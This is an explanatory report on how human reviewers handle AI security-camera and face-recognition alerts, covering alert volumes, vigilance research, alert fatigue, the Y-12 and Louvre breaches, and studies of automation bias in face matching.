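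Checking 55 alerts a day at 45 seconds each would take about 40 minutes. Supervisors acknowledged only a little over 60% of them, sometimes hours or days late, because they also had a station to run and using the system was voluntary. The queueing formula assumes a reviewer who does nothing else, so it would be far too optimistic here. TfL eventually set the system to acknowledge alerts automatically after an hour, which shortened the recorded response times without anyone looking at the video sooner.

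Staff also had the noisiest triggers turned off. These included the bicycle and scooter detectors, which couldn't distinguish an e-scooter from a child's scooter. The litter detector was very accurate, but it was turned off too because it kept reporting real newspapers and paper cups.

### Gun alerts in Baltimore County

Guns are the hardest case for this calculation because they are very rare in schools and missing one could be fatal. In 2023, Baltimore County's public schools in Maryland bought Omnilert, software that searches camera images for guns. A state inspector general found that the software had since sent staff thousands of alerts, fewer than 1% of which required notifying the police, the local news site The Banner reported in 2025.

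That 1% covers alerts that were serious enough to pass on, and some of those were false too. In November 2025, police searched Parkville High School after an Omnilert alert and found no weapon, according to the AI Incident Database. The share of alerts that showed a real gun is therefore probably well below 1%.

Precision is low mainly because school cameras hardly ever film a gun, not because the software raises alerts unusually often. "Thousands" of alerts over about two years could mean 3 to 14 a day for the whole county. The system covers more than 7,000 cameras, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), and the inspector general put the number at 9,500. On average, each camera raises less than one alert a year.

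The workload is small too. Reviewers canceled a false alert at Kenwood High School within about two minutes, in the only case with a published timeline. Even at two minutes each, 14 alerts a day would take less than half an hour. Baltimore County's reviewers have enough time to check the alerts, but they must stay ready to recognize a real gun after seeing hundreds of images of other objects.

### What a false-alarm filter removes

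Companies that monitor alarms report a lower share of false alarms than police do, partly because they count different things. In a 2026 HiveWatch survey of 300 US security professionals, respondents reported an average of 342 alarms a day, about 32% of them false. Those at organizations with 1,000 or more employees reported over 420 a day, nearly 44% of them false. *You're Sure Your SOC Can Detect Coordinated Threats. Can You Prove It?*, in Security Management, gives these figures but doesn't define a false alarm. Police see a false alarm rate of 90% or more, but a control room may count a propped-open door as a true alarm, and police wouldn't be called about one.

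At 45 seconds each, 342 alarms take a little over four hours to check, but only 19% of the respondents said they always met their own targets for response and processing times. Alarms arriving in bursts and other duties might explain some of the missed targets. Ryan Schonfeld, the chief executive of HiveWatch, blames poor execution and says that almost nobody tracks detection accuracy. HiveWatch has a commercial interest in that explanation, but the French and London trials suggest he is right about the tracking.

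Vendors more often publish the share of false alarms they remove. Verisure, which has about 6.2 million customers in Europe and Latin America, reports in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that its monitoring centers "typically achieve more than 99% filtering of false alarms" by combining AI risk prediction with human staff. The company also credits a new outdoor camera, which distinguishes people from animals, with a 28% fall in outdoor alarm triggers in France.

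Like Ambient.ai's 95%, neither figure accounts for real alarms that were filtered out. Suppose 1,000 alarms come in and 20 are real, the low end of the 2–6% that the Electronic Security Association quotes for alarms in general. A filter that removes 99% of the false alarms leaves about 10 of them. If it keeps all 20 real alarms, two-thirds of the remaining alarms are real. If it keeps only 10, the share falls to half, and ten customers with real emergencies get no help. The company could advertise "99% filtering" in both cases. Verisure also reports more than 417,000 incidents in 2025 that needed help on site, so its filter clearly lets many real alarms through, but the number of real alarms it stopped would be more informative.

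Even after filtering, there can be too many alerts for people to check. Security World's *Cloud AI Video Boosts Scalable, Efficient Security Monitoring* promotes cloud platforms that reduce tens of thousands of raw alerts to as few as four to six "actionable" ones per camera per day. SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen people to watch them. At five alerts per camera, it would get 350,000 a day, and clearing them would take more than 180 reviewers on duty around the clock, each checking 80 an hour.

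Misses probably go unreported because they are embarrassing and take a long time to find. If one in every 1,000 alarms that a filter closes is real, a reviewer who checked 1,000 closed alarms at random would have only a 63% chance of finding at least one. At 45 seconds per alarm, the check would take twelve and a half hours.

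## What do long watches and false alerts do to human attention?

Reviewers usually miss more as a long watch goes on, although queueing formulas assume they perform equally well throughout a shift. A run of false alerts can also change how they respond to the next alert. These two problems overlap but have different causes, and a remedy for one can make the other worse.

### Watching for something that hardly ever happens

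In 1943 the British commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. He built a similarly dull task in which a pointer moved around a clock-like dial in regular steps, and the watcher had to report its occasional double steps.

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes Mackworth's 1948 results, which still influence how the subject is studied. People watching a pointer missed more of its double steps after the first half hour, and people listening for sounds showed the same decline. A half-hour break restored detection, as did a telephone call or telling watchers how well they were doing. Urging them to be especially attentive, the cheapest remedy available to managers, had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five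 minutes greatly reduced the decline. Jumping spiders also get worse at responding over time, and caffeine helps them too, so poor work discipline can't be the whole explanation.

It is less clear what declines. Since the 1960s, psychologists have mostly used signal detection theory, which separates two reasons for missing a target. One is low sensitivity, which means the person has trouble telling targets from everything else. The other is a strict criterion, which means the person wants a lot of evidence before reporting a target.

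Suppose a guard starts the night by confirming 84% of the clips that show an intruder and 16% of those that don't. If those rates fall to 50% and 2% by 4 a.m., the guard can tell the clips apart as well as before but now wants much stronger evidence before confirming one. If they are 69% and 31% instead, the guard has become worse at telling the clips apart. More intruders get through in both cases, but false confirmations fall in the first and rise in the second. A site that counts only the incidents it caught therefore can't tell which change has happened.

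The first two experiments to apply the theory, both published in 1963, had conflicting results. Broadbent and Gregory found that watchers became stricter, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that they lost sensitivity. Some early researchers thought the pace of events explained the difference, because watchers become stricter when events are slow and lose sensitivity when events are fast. If so, a quiet night desk and a rapid run of alarms would harm reviewers in different ways.

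Thomson and colleagues later argued that much of the measured loss of sensitivity is an illusion. Many modern tasks are so easy that watchers make almost no false reports. If watchers become stricter about what they report, their false reports can hardly fall further, so only their detections drop, and the standard formulas then give a lower sensitivity. To test this, the researchers asked people to report any word that named a four-legged animal, and gave one group some tempting wrong answers, such as animals without four legs. Based only on responses to the targets and the tempting words, people in that group had become stricter but no less sensitive.

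Klein and Feltmate accept that the illusion can occur but think some losses of sensitivity may still be real. They also stress a third possibility, that the watcher stops attending altogether by looking away, daydreaming or falling asleep. This is hard to distinguish in the data from the other two changes combined. It may be the most ordinary explanation for a missed intruder in a control room.

Most of these experiments used dials, flashes and simple shapes, while camera footage is more varied and its operators have practice. Donald (2015), in *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance*, tested 42 working camera operators for 90 minutes and found no decline in performance for the group as a whole. A second stage added 31 novices and split the operators by the kind of surveillance they did at work. Novices and generalists got worse during the session,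 while specialists held steady for the first hour and then improved. Experience with a particular kind of surveillance may prevent this decline, but splitting 42 operators left small groups, and people who are naturally good at watching may be more likely to become specialists.

The participants' overall performance is more worrying than the trend over time. The 73 participants detected only half of the target behaviors and raised many false alarms. Someone can miss half of all incidents without showing a vigilance decrement if their detection rate starts at 50% and stays there.

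Even well-rested people can overlook something in plain view because they are looking for something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, an experiment on experienced and inexperienced operators, cites earlier research which found that whether viewers notice an unexpected object depends most on what they are ready to see. A guard watching a fence for climbers might therefore miss smoke behind it.

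### Where the 20-minute claim comes from

People in the security trade often quote a much starker result, that a guard misses nearly everything after about 20 minutes of watching screens. Security Buyer's *Editor’s view* says guards miss over 90% of the information by then, and credits unnamed research "quoted extensively on the web". *The Human Ceiling*, from the vendor Ambient.ai, makes a milder claim, that detection falls below acceptable levels after about 20 minutes. It cites Mackworth and a 1999 publication linked to Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research center.

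That publication is a guide to security technology for schools, available from the US Office of Justice Programs. It describes experiments that Sandia ran for the Department of Energy some 20 years earlier, with people who watched monitors for several hours a day. After 20 minutes, according to the guide, most people's attention had fallen "well below acceptable levels". The passage doesn't give figures, cite the original experiments or define an acceptable level. The Department of Energy guards nuclear material, so its standard may have been so demanding that a fairly small decline in attention would have failed it.

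Mackworth's work gives little support for a 20-minute limit either, since the decline it established came after the first half hour. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which detection fell by 15% over 30 minutes of a monotonous task, far short of 90%. Donald's operators, as a group, showed no decline over 90 minutes.

Advice on how long operators should watch is inconsistent. *Human Factors of CCTV* (Schreibers, Landman and Pikaar, 2012) reviewed about 40 publications and called the available design guidance disappointing. One of its sources recommended 20-minute blocks with five-minute rests, but noted that others allow three hours of continuous general surveillance. For railroad crossings, the same source suggested that detection is best when an inspection lasts less than five minutes. The right limit probably depends on the scene and the task.

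Attention can therefore decline within a short watch, as the trade claims, and 20 minutes is plausible for some dull tasks. The claimed 90% loss doesn't fit any of these results.

The guide's practical advice has held up better than its statistic. It discourages schools from paying someone to stare at monitors but accepts live video when, as in alert review, an alarm directs a person to one screen for one decision, such as whether to unlock a door for a visitor.

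### The camera nobody had called up

During the Louvre theft of October 2025, the guards' main problem was that they didn't have the relevant picture in front of them, rather than that they weren't paying attention. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026) records the evidence that Noël Corbin, who co-wrote the official inquiry, gave under oath to a parliamentary committee in February 2026. Corbin said the window alarm worked within two seconds and the display-case alarms worked instantly. Someone in the control room called the police at 9:35:33, but nobody pulled up the images from the only working camera near the break-in until 9:38.

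That was about four minutes after the robbery began, according to 6abc's *Louvre robbery would have been foiled if police alerted 30 seconds earlier*. The figure of up to eight minutes, which Smithsonian Magazine also gives, probably counts from the thieves' arrival, because ASIS International places the call to the police five minutes into the events, which would mean they began at around 9:30.

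The picture was poor, but it clearly showed the preparations, including a lift carrying the thieves up the outside of the building. Without that picture, the person who called the police couldn't tell them where the thieves had got in. The officers assumed they had entered through the glass pyramid, headed there and passed the thieves as they were leaving. Corbin thought an earlier look at the camera could have gained the missing 30 seconds, but so could a stronger window or a more precise location for the police.

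Even an attentive guard could not have watched a feed that wasn't on a screen. AI software doesn't need a screen, but it would have had to flag a lift outside a museum window, which is usually there for repairs. A guard would then have had to take the alert seriously. The museum rated intrusion as a minor risk, at 8 on a scale of 64, and in 2024 only 3% of its visitor and surveillance staff had training in theft and intrusion.

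Equipment also gets in operators' way outside the Louvre. *Not the Usual Suspects* (2010), a field study based on observations and interviews with 38 operators in 13 control rooms, lists poorly configured technology among the failures.

### How false alerts change the next response

People use "alert fatigue" to describe several different problems. A guard may be tired, may have learned to expect nothing, may have stopped believing the system, or may have more alerts than time to handle them. Even a well-rested guard with a bad detector could come to expect nothing and stop believing the system within a morning.

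In a 1969 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report any row in which one disc was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disc ranged from 2% to 36%. When targets were rarer, people were more reluctant to say yes, so they detected a smaller proportion of the targets but also made fewer false reports. Their ability to tell the rows apart didn't change as the task went on.

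Even in the 2% condition, targets were about twice as common as true alerts are at the hypothetical site with 200 false alerts and 1.9 true ones a day. Control rooms also differ from the experiment in that operators don't have to judge a new picture every two seconds, and an intruder is more interesting than a disc.

One explanation for the reluctance is probability matching, in which people gradually adjust how often they report a target to how often targets appear. New watchers expect too many targets, then learn that they are rarer. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supports this as a major reason watchers become stricter about what they report. A guard who correctly learns that almost every alert is false could therefore start missing more real targets without being tired.

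That lesson is partly sound. Suppose a blurred shape in a clip is 20 times as likely to appear when there is an intruder as when there isn't. If half of all alerts are true, the guard can be 95% sure there is an intruder. If there are 1.9 true alerts for every 200 false ones, the same shape makes an intruder only 16% likely. The guard is right to be doubtful, but cancelling the alert would usually be a mistake, because a 16% chance of an intruder is high enough to justify checking further.

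Matching can also make a skilled reviewer miss real incidents. At the same site, a reviewer who confirms 95% of true alerts and cancels 95% of false ones passes on about 12 alerts a day, ten of them false. If the reviewer becomes strict enough to pass on only about two a day, which is the number of real incidents, the usual model in signal detection theory implies that they will dismiss 30% of the true alerts, even though their eyesight and concentration are as good as before.

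Disbelief in the system is a different problem, because it affects whether the guard examines the picture at all. A guard who no longer trusts the alerts may open them late, glance at them or leave them unopened. Automation researchers distinguish compliance, acting when the system raises an alert, from reliance, assuming that all is well when it doesn't. A false alert gives the guard a direct reason to comply less next time. A missed event should reduce reliance, but the guard rarely hears about it. Ordinary experience in a control room therefore teaches guards to distrust alerts far more than the absence of alerts, even though learning to distrust the absence of alerts may matter more.

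Field records rarely show whether staff left an alert unanswered because they doubted it or because they lacked time. The supervisors at Willesden Green who left alerts unacknowledged were busy running a station, but some may also have stopped trusting the system.

Operators can be overloaded even if every alert is true. Most of the literature that Schreibers and colleagues reviewed sets a maximum of 16 live images per operator, and some research found that operators were much less likely to detect an incident when they had more than 100 cameras each. *The Human Ceiling* describes a city where proactive surveillance fell by up to 47% after the number of cameras rose from 14 to 146. This finding comes from a vendor's summary of another study, and operators may have had less time for proactive surveillance because they were handling more requests. The same document cites an evaluation in which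 operators averaged roughly one arrest per 967 hours of monitoring, or about one every 120 eight-hour shifts.

Haste also deprives skilled operators of the extra time they appear to take to look at ambiguous footage before deciding whether an event is suspicious. The University of Bristol's *'Waiting strategy' helps street camera operators to judge suspicious events* reports this finding from a study of street-camera operators led by Christina Howard, a psychologist at Nottingham Trent University. The police officers in Cannes, who handled an alarm every 44 seconds, had little time for a longer look.

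### Three fences at Y-12

The Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, processes and stores uranium for the US nuclear weapons program. It planned to spend about $150 million on security in fiscal year 2012. Early on July 28 of that year, three trespassers cut through three fences around the building that holds its highly enriched uranium and defaced the building before any guard saw them in person. The U.S. Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes in detail how the guards responded.

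The sensors set off several alarms, and the guards knew about them immediately but didn't promptly send anyone to look. An officer inside the building, right beside the point of entry, checked the area with a movable camera but didn't notice the trespassers, even though the camera showed them breaking through. Another officer silenced a local alarm without looking out through the gun port or the viewing glass.

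The trespassers then beat on the outside wall with a hammer. Officers took them for maintenance workers, who they said often turned up in the dark without warning. The office that coordinates shifts confirmed that repair crews sometimes worked early in the morning, but said the work had an established approval process. The investigators couldn't reconcile the two accounts.

The officer who finally drove to the scene stayed in the car to take a call from a supervisor and noticed the trespassers only when they walked up and surrendered. The officer didn't draw a weapon or secure the area, and let them wander about and take things out of their backpacks. A supervisor had to come to bring the scene under control.

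Broken equipment made the alarms harder to check. A fixed camera covering the point of entry had been broken for about six months. Another feature, which the Inspector General doesn't identify, would probably have revealed the trespassers as soon as they entered the security zone, but it wasn't working and nobody knew for how long. Staff had tested whether devices sent a signal, but not whether all their features worked. The site classed cameras as "security significant" rather than critical, so repairs could wait. Officers often found out that a camera wasn't working only when they needed it to check an alarm.

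The site made up for broken devices with substitutes, such as sending an officer to look when an alarm went off. A senior headquarters official told investigators that overuse of these substitutes, together with false alarms, may have made the guards complacent. This is the most direct evidence that false alarms contributed, but it is tentative. The Inspector General doesn't say how many false alarms the guards had answered in the weeks before. An officer who keeps walking out to a fence and finding nothing has even more reason to expect nothing next time than one who cancels clips at a desk.

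Alert fatigue only partly explains the Y-12 break-in. Poor maintenance, bad communication and confusion about the rules all contributed, and even an attentive officer could have mistaken the hammering for repairs. An AI person detector would probably have flagged the figures that the officer missed on camera, but it would also have flagged every roofer.

An assessment in May 2012 had concluded that the site's systems were highly likely to detect intruders, but the U.S. Department of Energy Office of Inspector General pointed out that it covered only the alarm system. The site's managers had evidence that an alarm would sound but much less evidence about what a guard would do next. After the breach, the site took steps to reduce false alarms. According to *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, by the government watchdog group POGO, a later audit found that the site had spent more than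 $50 million on security upgrades without developing the required method for managing and integrating its systems.

### What a tired reviewer is worth

Suppose that, without a reviewer, the site with 200 false alerts and 1.9 true ones a day would send somebody to every alert. A reviewer who cancels 95% of the false alerts prevents 190 unnecessary dispatches a day. If the same person wrongly dismisses 5% of the true alerts, about one real incident goes unanswered every ten or eleven days.

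Before wages, review is worth having if the dispatches it prevents would have cost more than the incidents it loses. The most that a miss can cost, measured in false dispatches, is:

limit = (false alerts canceled per day) / (true alerts dismissed per day)

For the attentive reviewer, the limit is 190 / 0.095, or 2,000. If fatigue raises wrong dismissals to 40%, the site misses 0.76 incidents a day, more than five a week, and the limit falls to 250. If a false dispatch costs $100, an invented figure, the limits are $200,000 and $25,000 per miss. If a typical miss costs $50,000, the attentive reviewer saves the site money, while the tired one loses it money even before wages.

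The 40% is an assumption, but the reviewer who passes on only two alerts a day still dismisses 30% of true alerts, with a limit of about 350. That reviewer also cancels nearly all the false alerts that the more generous reviewer let through, but this makes little difference because there were only ten of those a day.

The reviewer's wages reduce the limits further. If a day of review costs as much as 50 false dispatches, the limits fall to roughly 1,500 for the attentive reviewer and 180 for the tired one.

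How much a reviewer helps depends heavily on what the site would do without one. Very few police forces would come to the same address 202 times a day, and those that did would soon stop hurrying, so the false alerts would wear out the responders instead. If the realistic alternative is to ignore the alerts, even a tired reviewer who catches 60% of the real incidents is a great improvement. The harm from a false dispatch also varies, from small when a guard walks down a corridor to potentially enormous when armed officers enter a school.

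### Does filtering cure the problem?

Vendors usually address alert fatigue by having AI remove false alerts before a person sees them. Will MacDonald, who manages video security products at Motorola Solutions, argues for this in Security Management's *How to Use AI Responsibly to Prevent SOC Analyst Burnout*. An agent could also merge the alerts from one break-in into a single summary. MacDonald cites a survey in which analysts faced 1,000 to 5,000 alerts per shift, but that survey probably concerned cybersecurity, so it is weak evidence about alerts from cameras and doors.

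MacDonald also concedes that AI handles ambiguity badly. The obvious safeguard is to pass uncertain cases to a person, though MacDonald says this creates "more low-quality alert noise". A company can reduce that noise by letting the agent close more uncertain cases itself, but then nobody reviews those cases.

A very good filter would relieve several of the pressures on a reviewer. If it removed 99% of the false alerts at the hypothetical site and kept all the true ones, two false alerts and 1.9 true ones would remain each day. The reviewer would have no queue and would have good reason to believe each alert. Alerts would arrive about six hours apart on average.

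Most sites have far fewer than two real incidents a day. A site with one real incident a month and the same two false alerts a day would get about 60 false alerts for each true one, and the reviewer's screen would be blank nearly all the time. Baltimore County's gun-detection reviewers work in roughly these conditions. Each real incident that the filter removes by mistake makes true alerts even rarer.

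Mackworth's findings apply only partly to a desk where guards respond to alerts. His wartime task required continuous watching, whereas an alert can make a noise, and an interruption helped restore detection in his experiments. A guard who does other work until an alert sounds may not lose attention in the same way. But a guard who sees a real incident once a month gets little practice at recognizing one, and almost no feedback on misses unless the site adds test alerts.

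The alerts left after filtering are also likely to be harder to judge. A filter removes the easy cases first, such as branches and shadows, so the remaining false alerts are the ones that look most like intruders. A reviewer who canceled 95% of the original mix of alerts would probably do worse on these.

Even if the reviewer's accuracy holds up, there is much less left to gain from review:

| Alerts and reviewer | False dispatches prevented per day | Real incidents dismissed per day | Limit on the cost of a miss, in false dispatches |
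|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, attentive | 190 | 0.095 | 2,000 |
| Unfiltered, tired | 190 | 0.76 | 250 |
| Filtered, attentive | 1.9 | 0.095 | 20 |
| Filtered, tired | 1.9 | 0.76 | 2.5 |

When only two false alerts a day remain, it may be cheaper to send a guard to every alert than to pay someone to cancel the false ones. If armed police respond, there is still a strong case for checking first, because a false dispatch could do as much harm as missing a real threat.

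## Which AI errors can a human reviewer catch?

Checking an alert before sending armed police helps only if the reviewer can tell when the alert is wrong. Sometimes one look at the picture is enough. In other cases, a wrong alert comes with the same picture as a correct one. When the AI misses something, there is no alert to check.

### What the reviewer can see

The easiest errors to catch are those where the software misreads an object in a clear image. The gun detector in Cannes reacted to people scratching their noses, and an officer watching those clips could presumably see that nobody had a gun. The reviewer's advantage over the software shrinks as the image gets worse. On a wet night at 40 meters, a guard may be as likely as the detector to mistake a phone for a pistol.

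Other alerts describe the scene correctly but have a harmless explanation, like the alerts about unattended objects in French stations that turned out to be cleaning equipment. The reviewer needs local knowledge to cancel these. A guard who works in the building may know where the cleaners leave their trolleys, but a reviewer at a remote center that covers 200 sites probably doesn't. Local knowledge can also mislead, as it did when the officers at Y-12 mistook the trespassers' hammering for routine repairs.

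A wrong face match is much harder to spot. Face recognition software raises an alert when two faces look similar, so the wrong matches that reach a reviewer tend to be between people who look alike.

A reviewer can't catch an out-of-date watchlist entry by comparing faces. Suppose a shop bans a man for a year and nobody removes him from the watchlist afterwards. The system flags him, the reviewer correctly confirms that the faces match, and a guard throws out a customer who has every right to be there. Preventing this error requires checking the list itself. The rules for New Zealand supermarkets in Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) require two members of staff to check each new entry and stores to review the entries every quarter. An offender's entry expires within two years and an accomplice's after three months.

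An out-of-date door permission is even harder to catch. If a former employee's badge still works, the door opens normally and the system raises no alert for a human to review.

### Why approval can't fix misses

Suppose the software detects a share *d* of real incidents and the reviewer confirms a share *h* of the true alerts. Then:

share of real incidents that get a response = *dh*

At the hypothetical site with 200 false alerts and 1.9 true ones a day, the software detects 95% of real incidents. If a reviewer confirms 95% of the true alerts, about 90% of real incidents get a response. Even a perfect reviewer couldn't raise that above 95%, because approving or canceling alerts can screen out false ones but can't catch incidents the software missed.

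A reviewer can only sometimes catch an incident that the AI missed or wrongly dismissed. A reviewer who opens a clip of a propped-open door may happen to notice an intruder in it. If an agent needs approval to close an alarm, the reviewer can also catch alarms that the agent was wrong to dismiss, but not incidents for which the detector raised no alarm.

A guard who watches the cameras independently and can raise an alarm reduces misses. If the guard spotted half of the incidents the software missed, misses would fall from 5% to 2.5%. Participants in Donald's camera experiment detected roughly half of the incidents, but a guard would probably catch a smaller share of the software's misses, because darkness and distance make incidents harder to see for both people and software. This check also requires paying someone to watch all the footage, or at least a sample of it.

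### Picking a face from a list of lookalikes

The best evidence on reviewers comes from face recognition, where researchers can know whether two photos show the same person. The Australian Passport Office uses software to look for applicants who already hold a passport under another name. The software returns the most similar faces in the database, and an officer decides whether any of them is the applicant. Police searches after an incident use similar candidate lists, according to NPL (2025), the report of a test commissioned by the British government.

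*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) recreated this task with real passport photos. Each person saw an applicant's photo above eight candidates the software had picked from a database of more than a million. Half the lists included an older photo of the applicant. In the main comparison, participants had 18 seconds to choose a face or answer that the applicant wasn't there.

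The 24 passport officers who did this as part of their job were right on 48% of the lists, the same rate as 48 untrained students and members of the public. A person who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50% but caught no fraud. The software does much better at its own task. In a US government benchmark that searched 1.6 million police mugshots, it put the right face among its top eight about 90% of the time.

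The officers had worked there for eight years on average, but their accuracy was unrelated to length of service. Individual passport staff scored from 20% to 85%. More time probably wouldn't have helped much, because students in an earlier round with no time limit scored only 45% on adult faces and 39% on children's.

Seven specialist examiners, who compare faces in suspected fraud cases, got 69% of the lists right. They did better than everyone else because they chose wrong faces less often, but they overlooked the applicant just as often. The group was small, and White and colleagues couldn't tell whether training had made the examiners better or people who were already good at the task had ended up in the job.

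The test was unusual in that the adults' older photos were taken almost ten years earlier on average, and half of the lists represented fraud, which is much rarer in practice. White and colleagues cite an estimate of one fraudulent passport application in 400, so an officer who checks 60 lists a day would meet one about every seven working days. People tend to miss rare targets more often, so officers may well miss a larger share of fraudulent applications at work than in the experiment.

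A guard at a shop door has an easier job, with one candidate instead of eight and the actual person nearby, but can still accept a wrong match. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) found that passport officers who compared ID photos with people standing in front of them accepted 14% of the photos that showed someone else.

### How a displayed match changes the reviewer's mind

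Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) measured something close to it by showing 376 volunteers 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some volunteers saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", that supposedly came from a computer or another human. Half of the volunteers who saw labels got one label for a given pair and the rest got the opposite, so the labels were useless as evidence.

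| Label shown | Different people accepted as the same | Same person correctly recognized |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

Volunteers accepted 25% of wrong matches labeled "same person", about a third more than the 19% they accepted with no label. The margins of error for those two figures overlap slightly, but the difference between the "same person" label and its opposite is statistically clear. More volunteers said they distrusted identifications made by other people than by a computer, but labels attributed to either source swayed them equally.

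Howard and colleagues found that volunteers could tell matching faces from non-matching ones about as well with labels as without, but the "same person" label lowered the amount of resemblance they required before accepting a match. The study found no sign that people stopped looking carefully, which is the usual explanation for automation bias. If that is how the bias works, telling guards to pay attention won't remove it. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018), people followed the labels even though they were instructed not to. They also found it harder to overrule a wrong label than to judge the faces with no answer from the software.

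This matters for alert review because every face recognition alert is in effect a "same person" label, and the reviewer never sees the pairs that the software classed as different. The effect may also be stronger when a reviewer is most needed. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* that the software's answers swayed people more when the faces were masked.

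Lack of confidence has a similar effect. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Each person judged whether the faces matched, saw the answer from simulated software and then gave a final answer. The researchers set the software to be wrong on six of the 78 pairs. When it was wrong, people who had called their first answer a guess switched to agree with it 33% of the time, compared with 7% for those who had been "definitely" sure.

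Accuracy on those six pairs fell after people saw the software's wrong answer. It fell by about 45% when they viewed the faces for two or five seconds, and by 31% when they had ten seconds. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and there were only two such pairs at each speed, so it is still unclear whether hurrying makes reviewers accept more of the software's errors.

### Dismissing software that is right

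Reviewers also make the opposite error, called disuse, in which they reject correct output. In the same experiment, people were right 65% of the time before they saw the software's answer and 79% afterwards. The software was right 92% of the time, as the researchers had told everyone, so people would have been more accurate if they had always accepted its answer.

In the published counts, the software gave a wrong answer 774 times across all participants' trials, and people dropped a correct answer to agree with it in 138 of those cases. They switched from a wrong answer to the software's correct one 1,513 times, so its advice helped far more often than it hurt. But they still finished with about 2,100 wrong answers. At most 774 of these came on trials where the software was also wrong, so more than 1,300 went against correct advice. Disuse (rejecting correct advice) therefore caused more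 errors than automation bias (accepting wrong advice).

One reason may be that people couldn't look at the faces again after seeing the software's answer. That isn't the whole explanation, because *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches but can bias users* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) still found disuse when people could look again. The researchers showed 110 Londoners 160 pairs of faces, of which only 16 were of different people. The software got every pair right, and participants had been told that it was more than 99.9% accurate on similar tests. The software improved their accuracy, but none of them reached 100%.

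Impostors are hard for anyone checking badges at a door to catch because nearly everyone who comes in is genuine. Mueller and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people missed a quarter of the mismatched pairs when mismatches made up half of all pairs, and almost half of them when mismatches made up only a tenth.

They also tested two ways of displaying the software's result. One group saw a similarity score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for a match, and the other saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups improved by a similar amount at telling matched pairs from mismatched ones. But the group that saw only the label leaned further towards answering "same" and so made more errors on the mismatched pairs. Its members also gained as much confidence on pairs that had barely crossed the threshold as on the clearest ones.

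Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend showing the score. Written evidence to the UK Parliament warns that scores can bias operators too, and may lead them to misidentify people with confidence. Both could be right, since a score is better than a bare label at showing when the software is uncertain. However, the software in this experiment made no errors, so nobody saw a high score next to the wrong person.

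Warning reviewers about the software's errors may reduce automation bias but increase disuse, and praising its accuracy could do the reverse. Neither would necessarily make reviewers better at telling which of the software's answers are wrong.

### Face recognition on the street

The police results look far better than the laboratory ones. London's Metropolitan Police uses street cameras to compare passers-by with a watchlist, and officers nearby decide whether to stop anyone the software flags. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) attributes 962 arrests to these operations in the year to September 2025. The force counted ten false alerts from more than three million faces, a rate of 0.0003%, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*.

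That rate is per face scanned. A reviewer would want to know the share of alerts that were false, which can be estimated from the same figures. If each arrest began with a separate correct alert, the ten false alerts were at most about 1% of all alerts. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* gives a later count of 12 false alerts in a year, again from more than three million faces.

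Facial recognition software wrongly picked out ten people, according to the Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*. Officers didn't stop four of them, spoke briefly to the other six, and arrested none. If the officers left the four alone because they could see that the faces didn't match, they caught four errors by looking and needed a conversation to catch the other six. Ten cases are too few for a reliable rate, but a reviewer who has only two pictures can't ask for the person's name, as an officer on the street can.

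| Operator | Faces scanned | Wrong matches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 10 | 962 arrests |
| British Transport Police trial, to September 2026 | Over 500,000 | 1 | No arrests directly from a match |
| Sussex Police | 180,000 | None reported | 61 alerts |
| Foodstuffs North Island, February to September 2024 | 226 million, with repeats | 534 alerts not confirmed by staff | About half of 1,742 alerts led staff to approach someone |

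The railway figures come from *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026), which updates the trial's earlier count. The software wrongly flagged about one face in 500,000 in the trial, compared with one in 300,000 for the Metropolitan Police, so it was no less accurate per face.

Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that Sussex Police call their system "100 percent" accurate. At the Metropolitan Police's error rate, scanning 180,000 faces would produce an average of 0.6 false alerts, so a force would more likely than not see none. These figures exclude people on the watchlists whom the cameras failed to recognize.

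Eight of the ten people in the Metropolitan Police's false alerts were Black. The force says the sample is very small and the imbalance isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't rule out a real difference.

### Two checks in the supermarket

The supermarket trial in New Zealand is a closer test of human review. Two trained staff had to verify every match before acting on it, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced*. Each of the 25 Foodstuffs stores in the trial used the software to spot people it had listed for violence or other seriously harmful behavior. During the trial, the company raised the alert threshold from 90% to 92.5%.

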